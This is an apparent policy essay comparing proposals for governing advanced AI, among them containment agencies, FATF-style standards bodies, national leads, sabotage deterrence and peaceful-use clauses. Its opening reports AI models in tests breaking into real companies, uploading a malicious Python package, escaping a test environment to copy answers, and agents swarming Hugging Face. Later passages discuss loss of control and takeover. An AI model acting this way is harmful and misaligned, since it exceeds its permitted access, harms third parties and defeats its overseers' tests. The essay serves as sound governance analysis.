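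Other developers then reported similar cases. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies. The models could reach these companies because a testing partner had accidentally left its environment connected to the internet. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the affected companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI got around the limits of its test environment to copy the answers.

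On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded with an open letter. Within a week, 499 people had signed it. The signatories want organisations to start by "airgapping" models that can carry out cyberattacks, which means disconnecting them from the internet. If a model has to stay connected, they want its developer to consider how poorly anyone can predict its behaviour before deciding what to let it do.

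The main tasks of the international body in the letter would be more modest than those of a regulator, as some headlines called it. It would consult governments and experts, then turn the best methods of alignment and containment into common standards. Organisations would report containment failures to it, and it would keep a register of them and publish the incidents later. The Anthropic case shows why a register could be useful, since victims do not always know that a model has attacked them.

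The signatories described some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, but his view is close to this. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he has argued the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risk. Common standards and incident reports are ordinary remedies for engineering failures, so a government that agreed with LeCun could still support this body, though it could hardly support a ban on superintelligence.

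The signatories also consider voluntary promises insufficient. A month before the letter, six American companies had signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it had no formal means of enforcement. Moonshot AI did not sign, and an accord between Washington and American firms is unlikely ever to cover it. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue systems. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister said in September he had discussed a "technology stability board" to evaluate models with his G7 counterparts.

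In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's own disclosure, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, led by the United States and with China as a member. Governments could create it by linking the American centre for AI standards with safety institutes in other countries, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

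The comparison with the IAEA overstates what Lehane described. The IAEA sends inspectors into its members' nuclear plants to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. Lehane talked about global standards and linked institutes, but not about foreign inspectors with a right to enter American data centres. His proposal would also suit OpenAI, which could keep developing its own models, while a joint project with a monopoly would reduce it to a contractor at best.

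An earlier statement by scientists from East and West, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests how the weaker kind of agency could become the stronger. An international body would first bring national safety authorities together and see that each country adopted a few basic measures. Developers would register their models and disclose information about them, and governments would agree on tripwires, meaning signs of danger that trigger a response. The body would set standards for verification only later. This order is probably more realistic than starting with inspectors, because governments would know what they wanted to inspect before they argued about access.

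### Rating governments instead of inspecting companies

In December 2026, Foreign Affairs published a plan by Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that would not use international inspectors. Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between China and the United States on the pace of AI development. He proposes a standards body modelled mainly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering and terrorist financing.

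The FATF publishes 40 Recommendations, and countries assess one another's laws and regulators in "mutual evaluations", as RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) explains. The FATF never inspects banks. It may put a country that falls short on its grey list, which brings closer monitoring and tends to deter investors and raise the cost of banking with other economies. It puts the worst cases on its black list and requires its members to apply extra checks to transactions involving those countries. Banks do most of the enforcement. A bank that mishandles a risky client may have to pay billions in fines and lose the relationships it needs to handle dollars, so many banks stop doing business with blacklisted countries. In June 2026 the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list, removed Namibia and Algeria, and kept Iran on the black list, according to the U.S. Treasury's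 *Financial Action Task Force’s June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026).

The organisation began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration rather than a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, including every major financial centre, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. This growth took almost four decades, and it made the lists more powerful because a listed country had fewer places left to take its business. Trager thinks governments could set up an AI body within months, and they probably could, but it might need much longer to become as influential.

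Trager's body would also start with a declaration at a summit. Its members would adopt common standards, which might forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks and require outside safety evaluations. The standards might also require that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI with little human involvement, be strictly supervised and possible to stop. The body would certify countries whose rules met the standards and name those whose rules did not. Members could refuse to import AI products from badly regulated places or to export chips, cloud computing and advanced models to them.

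In an earlier version of the plan, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested that a country might have to enforce these trade restrictions to be certified. A government that kept trading with uncertified countries would then risk losing its own access to the market.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, separately reached a similar conclusion. She argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because governments ran nuclear programmes at identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (September 2026), she proposed shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require the two countries to trust each other. This contrast between nuclear programmes and AI holds less well for the largest data centres, which outsiders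 can find, than for the models inside them.

Trager thinks compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. The body could find out whether the United States requires companies to report incidents by reading American laws and executive orders, without sending anyone to California. The FATF's history suggests that reading laws is not enough. Its evaluators have judged results as well as laws since 2013, and its new president says the system still needs to become more effective (Brown, *Intelligence back into FIUs*, 2026). Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) notes that countries apply the standards unevenly and warns that criminals could use AI to find the weakest jurisdictions.

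A system against money laundering can be useful even if it misses a lot of money, but a similar system for AI might fail at its main task if it missed one dangerous training run. Trager suggests that the body could also collect data from companies that supply computing power and receive information directly from leading developers. This would make the ratings more reliable, though it would bring back some of the monitoring that makes governments wary of an inspectorate.

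The FATF also gets much of its strength from banks' need for dollars. In AI, the countries whose rules matter most are the United States and China, and few others could cut them off without serious harm to themselves. Trager points to essential supplies that come from elsewhere, such as Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory chips and materials from Japan and Taiwan. He expects Washington and Beijing to join if their trading partners do. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would use pressure from customers as well as suppliers. In a commentary summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have backed the creation of an international AI agency.

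### What each proposal gives up

A joint project is meant to give its members a share of the benefits, a guarded place for dangerous research, and a say over the most powerful systems. The alternatives provide much less of each.

| Proposal | Benefit sharing | Place for frontier research | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Access to existing and specialised AI | None until the ban ends | Over the limits, mainly by the United States and China |
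| Containment agency | Not part of the plan | Companies' laboratories, under common containment rules | Over standards and the incident register |
| Standards body | Trade in AI with other members | Companies' laboratories, under national law | Over standards and ratings |

In *Cold War to Code War* (2024), Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, proposed that an international body fund safe and useful AI, so that every signatory had a stake in how fast the frontier moved. Miotti's June 2026 essay contains no such fund. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but no share in the income. They admit that the world would lose useful capabilities and that the United States would lose its lead, but accept these losses because they consider the race more dangerous. Governments that doubt the danger would see mainly the losses,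 and a fund like the one ControlAI proposed might do more to persuade them than further warnings about the race.

The loss of a place for research could be more serious, because the ban can end only if alignment research succeeds. Under Plan A, guarded AI systems would help with that research, because Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that people could do it without them. Scher and colleagues call reliance on such help "an irresponsible gamble", arguing that early systems may not be clever enough to solve the problem and that cleverer ones may not be safe to use. If Kokotajlo is right, the ban might last indefinitely, giving secret projects more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may eventually have to choose between that risk and ending the agreement.

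The containment agency and the standards body avoid this problem, since companies would continue their research in many separate laboratories. But the companies would also keep racing, with only safety rules to slow them. Trager accepts this because his body could start soon and later measures could build on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also includes a gradual route that begins with transparency and confidence-building, so supporters of a ban could treat an incident register as a first step, and supporters of a joint project could do the same.

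The proposals differ most over who would control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, between one and ten people would control the first one, if anyone could control it at all. A ban would prevent this by ensuring that nobody had one. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and they suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral checks. Under a containment agency, a company could follow every rule and still gain a decisive advantage. Trager's standards would put self-improving AI under strict supervision by the company's own government.

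## The case for national leads, deterrence and resilience

Trager's plan would leave AI development to companies under national law. Several other positions do the same without giving an international body a central role. Their supporters accept that AI is dual-use but rely on an allied lead over China, the threat of sabotage, or making society harder to damage.

### From the entente to a slower lead

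In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", the best-known plan for an allied lead. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, expand its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme had shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' position at the end of the Cold War.

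The strategy responds to the same problem as a joint project. Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would favour peace or democracy by itself, since it can help both sides in a conflict and is well suited to propaganda and surveillance. He concluded that the democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. Private companies would build it in close cooperation with their governments. He did not suggest that the democracies build it together.

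In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. The magazine Current Affairs called its division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, given what the American government was doing with its own army.

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* still called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could enforce a promise to stop. He thought only a slight moderation was possible. Keeping chips and chip-making equipment from China for a few years would give the democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully.

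By September, Amodei wanted to use up much more of the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, although they should not halt training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that he had seen from the break-in at Hugging Face what a swarm of misaligned agents would do, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

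Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators working inside each leading company with employee-like access, a step Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on self-improving AI, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles.

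The main change is in the purpose of the lead. In 2024, Amodei wanted it so that the democracies could win the competition and set the terms for everyone else. In 2026, he also wanted it to give them time to make AI safe. He still wants the lead to be "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*) and thinks a global pause is unlikely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs tighter chip controls and better protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of models.

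In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as whether they build it. He suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still considered a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

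Anthropic would gain from some of this, because requiring a certificate for each new level of capability could preserve the current ranking of AI companies. But a commercial motive does not make the argument wrong, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed the September essay within two days.

### How much time the lead is worth

Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. He also wants an extra year or two for safety work, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six or seven months behind. To get the remaining time, the democracies would need a wider lead, an agreement with China, or some other reason for China to slow down too.

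Daniel Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that have already worked, and benefit from leaks and espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

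A limit on American compute would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gave up half its chips would fall back by less than a third of a step.

If these estimates are right, the United States could slow down further on its own than Amodei's rule allows. Following his advice to stop Chinese companies from copying American models would widen the lead to perhaps 13 months. But it would also make China less dependent on American work, so China would no longer slow down when American companies did.

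Supporters of a lead also expect it to help in negotiations. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. They would also fund verification technology to make a later agreement possible. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they recommend only measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research turned out not to be dangerous.

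The Baruch Plan is a poor precedent for bargaining from strength, since the American negotiators were too confident of their lead to compromise. A government with a large lead in AI might be just as reluctant to trade it away. The weaker side may also be unwilling to wait for an offer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act was running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

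### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its plan on that fear of a rival's breakthrough. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and divides its plan into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

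The deterrence part concerns a state that tries to get superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. If the state loses control of its AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, in which it can ignore other countries' nuclear weapons. Its AI might, for example, find their missile submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence that works. Either outcome would harm its rivals, so they have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

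If a government made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres. A government that expects this response has little to gain from trying, because its rivals would wreck the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already exists, because data centres are fairly easy to sabotage.

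Like Plan A's mutual compute destruction, MAIM requires a state to act while its rival is still building, but it can begin without a deal. The state therefore needs to know what its rival is doing and decide when ordinary progress has become a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on which actions would lead to which responses, allow some view into one another's data centres, and build those data centres far from cities.

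Nonproliferation deals with terrorists and small hostile states, which the threat of sabotage would do little to restrain. Governments would track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, protect model weights from theft, and encourage companies to block malicious uses. Under competitiveness, a country would strengthen itself by making chips at home in case of a crisis over Taiwan, adopting AI in its armed forces, welcoming foreign AI scientists, and writing laws for AI agents.

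An advantage of the plan is that rivals don't need to trust each other or share a laboratory. But the line would be hard to define. Leading companies already use AI to develop better AI in order to sell products. A Chinese official may see the start of a bid for dominance in what an American official considers a commercial improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution.

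Competitiveness makes deterrence harder. Every chip factory and military AI system that strengthens a country also increases what it could do in a sudden bid for dominance, which gives rivals more to fear. Sabotage may also fail, since developers can restart a spoiled training run and a copy of the weights can survive when a building is destroyed. MAIM also only delays superintelligence. It does not provide the safety research that would make superintelligence acceptable, or settle who may eventually build it.

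### Preparing society

Racing and sabotage are both based on the assumption that a breakthrough in AI could quickly change the balance of power. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI's effects will arrive so fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, they take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

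Kapoor and his co-authors urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience means the ability to withstand disruption and recover from it. In Project Glasswing, for example, companies repaired their software before attackers had a similar model. Amodei mentions another example in a footnote, a "resilience market" in which a government promises to buy respirators and other protective equipment after a biological attack at a price fixed in advance, which gives suppliers a reason to stockpile them.

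Such measures don't require China's consent, and they help against dangers that a joint project would not address. Stockpiled respirators help in an outbreak whether the attacker used a frontier model, a small specialised program or no AI at all. Even Amodei, who expects powerful AI very soon, wrote in January that many of its social consequences could take a few years longer to appear.

But slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more than it protects people from attacks. A hospital may need years to change its procedures before a better model improves its care, but an attacker can shut down the hospital's computers without any such changes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not depend on an institution adopting them first. Defence is also harder in some fields than in others. Amodei thinks attack and defence may be more evenly matched in cyberspace than in biology, where a few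 people could do great harm.

Against a hostile state, he argues, defence depends on having AI about as good as the attacker's, because weaker systems would not keep up with its drones or cyberattacks. If he is right, resilience against states still depends on who is ahead. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, a lead of several months will rarely decide anything, and a joint project with a monopoly would be an expensive answer to an unlikely danger. Governments can fund resilience without settling this disagreement, which is a good argument for funding it but a weaker one for relying on it alone.

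### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

The main reply to plans for a national race is *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford. They wrote it soon after a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that make such a race attractive, then argue that the same assumptions make it disastrous.

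One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman add that such an advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up, or see the danger early and intervene. The other assumption is that governments understand this and act rationally, above all to ensure their own survival.

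Suppose the United States starts such a project. China understands that success would make its nuclear weapons useless, so it sees the project as a threat to its existence. It might decide that a limited cyberattack or conventional strike on data centres or chip factories is less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

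They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and they reject them all:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it.
- The United States might hide the project. But its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win, and so have no reason to attack. But it would expect that only in a very close race, which would leave the United States no time for safety.

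The American lead disappears if China can steal the model weights, but China has more reason to attack if it cannot. Soviet spies obtained important secrets even from the Manhattan Project.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI gave its owner the assumed decisive advantage. An AI able to defeat every army could defeat its owner's army too. A sudden jump in capability would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and older methods might not work on a much stronger system. Competition would also draw people and money away from safety research.

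Even if the United States kept control of a superintelligence and used it to defeat a foreign dictatorship, it might become a dictatorship itself. The company, project leader or security agency that ran the system would have the same decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also require fast, secret work, which would leave the public and Congress little room to set limits.

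### Trust and the payoffs

Some people accept that racing is dangerous but think it unavoidable because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman reply that the dangers change the payoffs and turn the race into a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. Their illustrative payoffs for one country are as follows.

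| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. On these numbers, holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one in nine, so it requires very little trust in the rival.

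Katzke and Futerman write that their analysis holds even if countries only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Restraint would still be stable once both sides expected it, but reaching that point would take more trust. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the prisoner's dilemma would return, and each country would race even if it trusted the other to hold back. The conclusion therefore depends on the illustration's assumption about how much governments value winning.

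The argument also supports mutual restraint, such as a verified ban on superintelligence, more directly than it supports a joint project.

### What a defender of a national lead can deny

The easiest assumption to give up is that a lead would bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Bauschard points out that a model's high score does not produce drones, which also need minerals, factories, energy and engineers, and that the United States and China may lead in different fields. On this view, a lead is worth having but would not leave the other side defenceless, so China has less reason to attack. But the lead also becomes less urgent, and its supporters can no longer argue that coming second would be fatal.

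Amodei can't easily give this answer. He believes that a Chinese lead could allow China to dominate the democracies militarily, and he doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against an AI that could find submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. If he is right, Chinese leaders can conclude that an American lead could allow the United States to dominate China.

A defender could instead deny that China would attack. The United States did not bomb the Soviet atomic programme between 1945 and 1949, although the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs with which to retaliate. China would be attacking a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. This is a serious reply, but the Soviet programme threatened only to end an American monopoly, whereas an American superintelligence could leave China at America's mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Katzke and Futerman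 that rivals would try to sabotage a bid for dominance. But they expect a well-understood threat of sabotage to prevent the bid, while Katzke and Futerman fear that the result would be war. Deterrence does little to help a defender who wants to make such a bid, because it works by making the bid fail.

Amodei's September plan addresses loss of control best, because a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. But a lead long enough for careful work may also be long enough to frighten China into attacking, and a shorter one would leave too little time for that work. The problem would be smaller if China could see that the democracies were using their lead to slow down. Evaluators inside American companies could help show this, but only if Chinese officials believed their reports.

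A defender can also argue that a democracy could keep control of its own project. In January Amodei proposed an absolute ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and worried about weapons with too few "fingers on the button". Katzke and Futerman have shown that a race is a bad time to write such limits, but not that the limits must fail. Slowing down would help with writing them too.

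The assumption that governments care mostly about survival is questionable. The coalition Amodei proposed in 2024 would seek not only safety but also a lasting advantage over its rivals and the spread of democracy. A government with such aims might prefer victory to mutual restraint and accept a high risk of war to win. Racing would then be rational for that government, but its preferences would also confirm the fears that might lead China to attack.

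Finally, the United States and China may not face the same choice. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In one outcome, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. Katzke and Futerman leave this case out because they give both sides the same payoffs. It is close to what Amodei fears from China, and his main remedy is to restrict chips. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not change that view. Evidence about what went wrong inside American laboratories might do more to slow China down, but Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such evidence with Beijing.

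## Can a joint project be kept peaceful?

China may fear an American lead in AI because it cannot know how the United States would use that lead. A joint project bound to peaceful purposes is meant to remove that fear, but its models would be as useful to an army as those of any company. Governments made similar promises about dual-use science when they founded three international organisations between the 1950s and the 1970s, and those promises have worked in very different ways.

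### Three peaceful-purpose clauses

The physics laboratory CERN has the strictest wording. Under its founding convention (FCDO 1960, a British treaty paper), CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Publication supports the ban because an army gains little from research that its enemies can also read. The convention also supports the ban by limiting CERN to fundamental research that is far from any use in weapons.

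But CERN cannot control what readers do with its published results. It has more control over licensees, who are bound by contract, and CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that its licences forbid military use. Its choice of partners has also caused disputes. The CERN Council extended its cooperation with an institute in Dubna, near Moscow, as an exception to its policy on Russia. Swissinfo reports that Ukraine's delegate, Borys Grynyov, objected that some of the institute's research has military uses. CERN's spokesman pointed out that the institute, like CERN, is an international organisation.

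The European Space Agency (ESA) works "for exclusively peaceful purposes", according to its convention (United Nations Treaty Series, 1983). ESA told the journalist Andrew Parsonson that this phrase prohibits only aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace. A space lawyer quoted by Parsonson in *Europe in Space* explains that "peaceful" can mean either non-military or merely non-aggressive, and that the second meaning allows defensive military work.

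In November 2025 ESA's members approved €1.35 billion for a programme that includes support for national defence, without changing the wording of the convention. *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (Breaking Defense, 2025) describes the programme as the first of its kind. ESA (2025) called the new mandate a historic change, but told Parsonson that it had always read the clause this way. The lawyer dates the broad reading back at least 20 years, while Breaking Defense writes that ESA disavowed any connection to defence for its first 50 years. Both accounts may be partly right, if ESA's lawyers accepted defence work long before its members openly paid for it.

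The members also shifted their funding towards security. They pledged about €167 million for the Earth-observation part of the new programme, against a request for €100 million, and left human and robotic exploration more than a fifth short of its €3.7 billion target.

The clause in the IAEA's Statute is narrower. The agency must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to further any military purpose. This covers the materials, equipment, services and information that the agency supplies or supervises, but not its members' other activities. The United States and the Soviet Union joined at the start while building thousands of nuclear weapons. But the IAEA is the only one of the three organisations whose founders gave it safeguards, the inspections and accounts that check for diversion to military use. It can apply them to a deal between two countries only if those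 countries ask.

### India's 1974 test

Canada and India made such a deal in April 1956, before the IAEA existed. Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and India agreed to use it only for peaceful purposes, according to the archive summary *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). The United States sold India 21 tons of the heavy water the reactor needed, in return for a similar promise. CIRUS produced plutonium as it ran, and the American contract gave no right to inspect how India used the plutonium.

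India thought that "peaceful purposes" allowed nuclear explosions, and its representatives argued that a country could use them to dig canals and reservoirs. In November 1970 the United States replied in a formal note that the technology of peaceful explosives was "indistinguishable" from that of weapons, and that using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive would break the contract. *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), a file prepared for a White House-level meeting, includes the note.

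The file correctly identified CIRUS as the likely source of plutonium for a test, because India's other American-assisted reactors were under inspection. It also shows that Washington had few good ways to respond. The United States could stop supplying uranium to an Indian power station, but India might then refuse to pay the $88 million it owed for the fuel and the plant. Sisco also warned that a mild reaction might encourage other countries close to a bomb, while with a severe one the United States would lose its remaining influence over India.

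India tested its device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS fuel (National Security Archive, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, 2011). In a telegram that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) noted that India had never accepted the American reading of the contract. He found no deception in India's earlier public statements that officials were studying peaceful explosions. India could probably have hidden the diversion. Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that someone could easily take enough material for a first device and record it as scrap or processing losses.

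The agreements had neither defined "peaceful" nor provided for inspection. Supplier countries slowly corrected both faults. After the test, they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose own account of its history appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2000). The group's 1978 guidelines required buyers to promise formally not to divert imports to nuclear explosives or to uninspected facilities, so a buyer could no longer defend an explosion by claiming a peaceful purpose such as digging a canal. The guidelines also required physical protection against theft and set conditions for passing imports on to a third country.

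The group was then inactive until 1991. By then Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, largely by buying dual-use equipment that was not on the group's list and using it to build items that were. In 1992, 18 years after India's test, the suppliers added a dual-use list and began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities instead of only on its imports. Without this condition, a country could burn imported uranium in its power stations and save its own for bombs.

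### From choosing research to serving users

The 1946 consultants tried to divide atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. An AI project would have to make a similar division at four stages.

| Stage | A possible peaceful-use rule | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of research | Fund civilian and defensive work, and refuse weapons work | Members direct money towards their own security needs |
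| Training | Leave out data and exercises that teach attack | General skills such as programming still help attackers |
| Access to weights | Keep all copies under the project's control | A stolen or released copy escapes every later rule |
| Deployment | Offer the model through a monitored service | Users hide their identity or purpose |

The first two stages depend on selective development, which means putting more effort into abilities that protect people than into those that harm them. The draft treaty in Forethought's Intelsat plan shows how hard this is to define. It defines "beneficial" AGI partly as AGI that improves the reasoning, decisions and cooperation of individuals and groups, which would include AGI that helps a military headquarters make better decisions. It defines "safe" models as ones that cannot help "rogue actors" carry out catastrophic plans, such as developing new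 bioweapons. This would restrain terrorists, but it does not specify what a member's government may do.

Selective development probably works better for specialised systems than for general ones. A project can decline to build missile guidance software, for example. But a general model that learns to write excellent programs is likely to be good at writing malicious ones too, although further training may make it refuse to do so.

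The third stage matters most because nobody can recall released weights. Canada had a similar problem after handing over the CIRUS reactor, when it could protest but could not take the reactor back. CERN's distinction between publications and contracts also applies. A project that keeps its weights can set conditions and withdraw access from anyone who breaks them, but it gives up most of its power to forbid military use if it publishes the weights.

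A project would have to control how its model's outputs are used, as well as the weights. The United States held that India's promise covered the plutonium from CIRUS and "subsequent generations" of plutonium made with it. A similar rule for AI would cover new models trained on the outputs of the project's model. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a model's outputs are text and code that anyone can store and mix with other data. Ho and colleagues warn that a widely used model may be difficult to protect from this kind of imitation.

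Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, shows the power and limits of a monitored service at the fourth stage. Elon Musk has said that its terms forbid offensive military use, yet Ukrainian forces have used it to operate drones. Russian units reportedly obtained terminals through third parties, despite SpaceX's considerable efforts to cut them off. A provider has more power over its service than Canada had over its reactor, but it has to identify the user and be willing to enforce its terms. Identifying users would be even harder for an AI project, because a request to translate a document or plan a delivery may not reveal that it comes from an army.

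A monitored service also restricts honest users. Ho and colleagues point out that companies limit access to their models to protect commercial secrets, which can prevent valuable uses that need deeper access. A joint project that kept its model weights private would impose the same limits on researchers in its member countries.

### Cyber defence as a test case

Cyber defence is a good test of these tools because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Ho and colleagues suggest that a shared project could use its models to fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and detect the misuse of other AI systems. It could also give experts a head start in studying new threats. But the models best suited to this work would also be easy to misuse.

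Selective development would help a little. The project could train a model to write repairs and refuse to write attack code. But a clear description of a flaw gives an attacker much of what he needs, and defenders often have to attempt an attack to learn whether a repair works. Publishing the repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who has not yet updated.

A monitored service could more practically check whether the user has permission. The project might search a company's software only at the company's request and send the results to nobody else. Nobody would then have to separate defensive skill from offensive skill. The rule would still miss some misuse, because anyone can copy open-source software and claim to help maintain it, and a spy agency could ask a friendly company to make the request.

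Staged access means giving defenders a model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos. How much this helps depends on how quickly they can use the head start. A large software company may repair a flaw in days, while a hospital may run old equipment that nobody updates. Outsiders also catch up as better algorithms make training cheaper, so even a project that lost no secrets could not preserve the head start for long.

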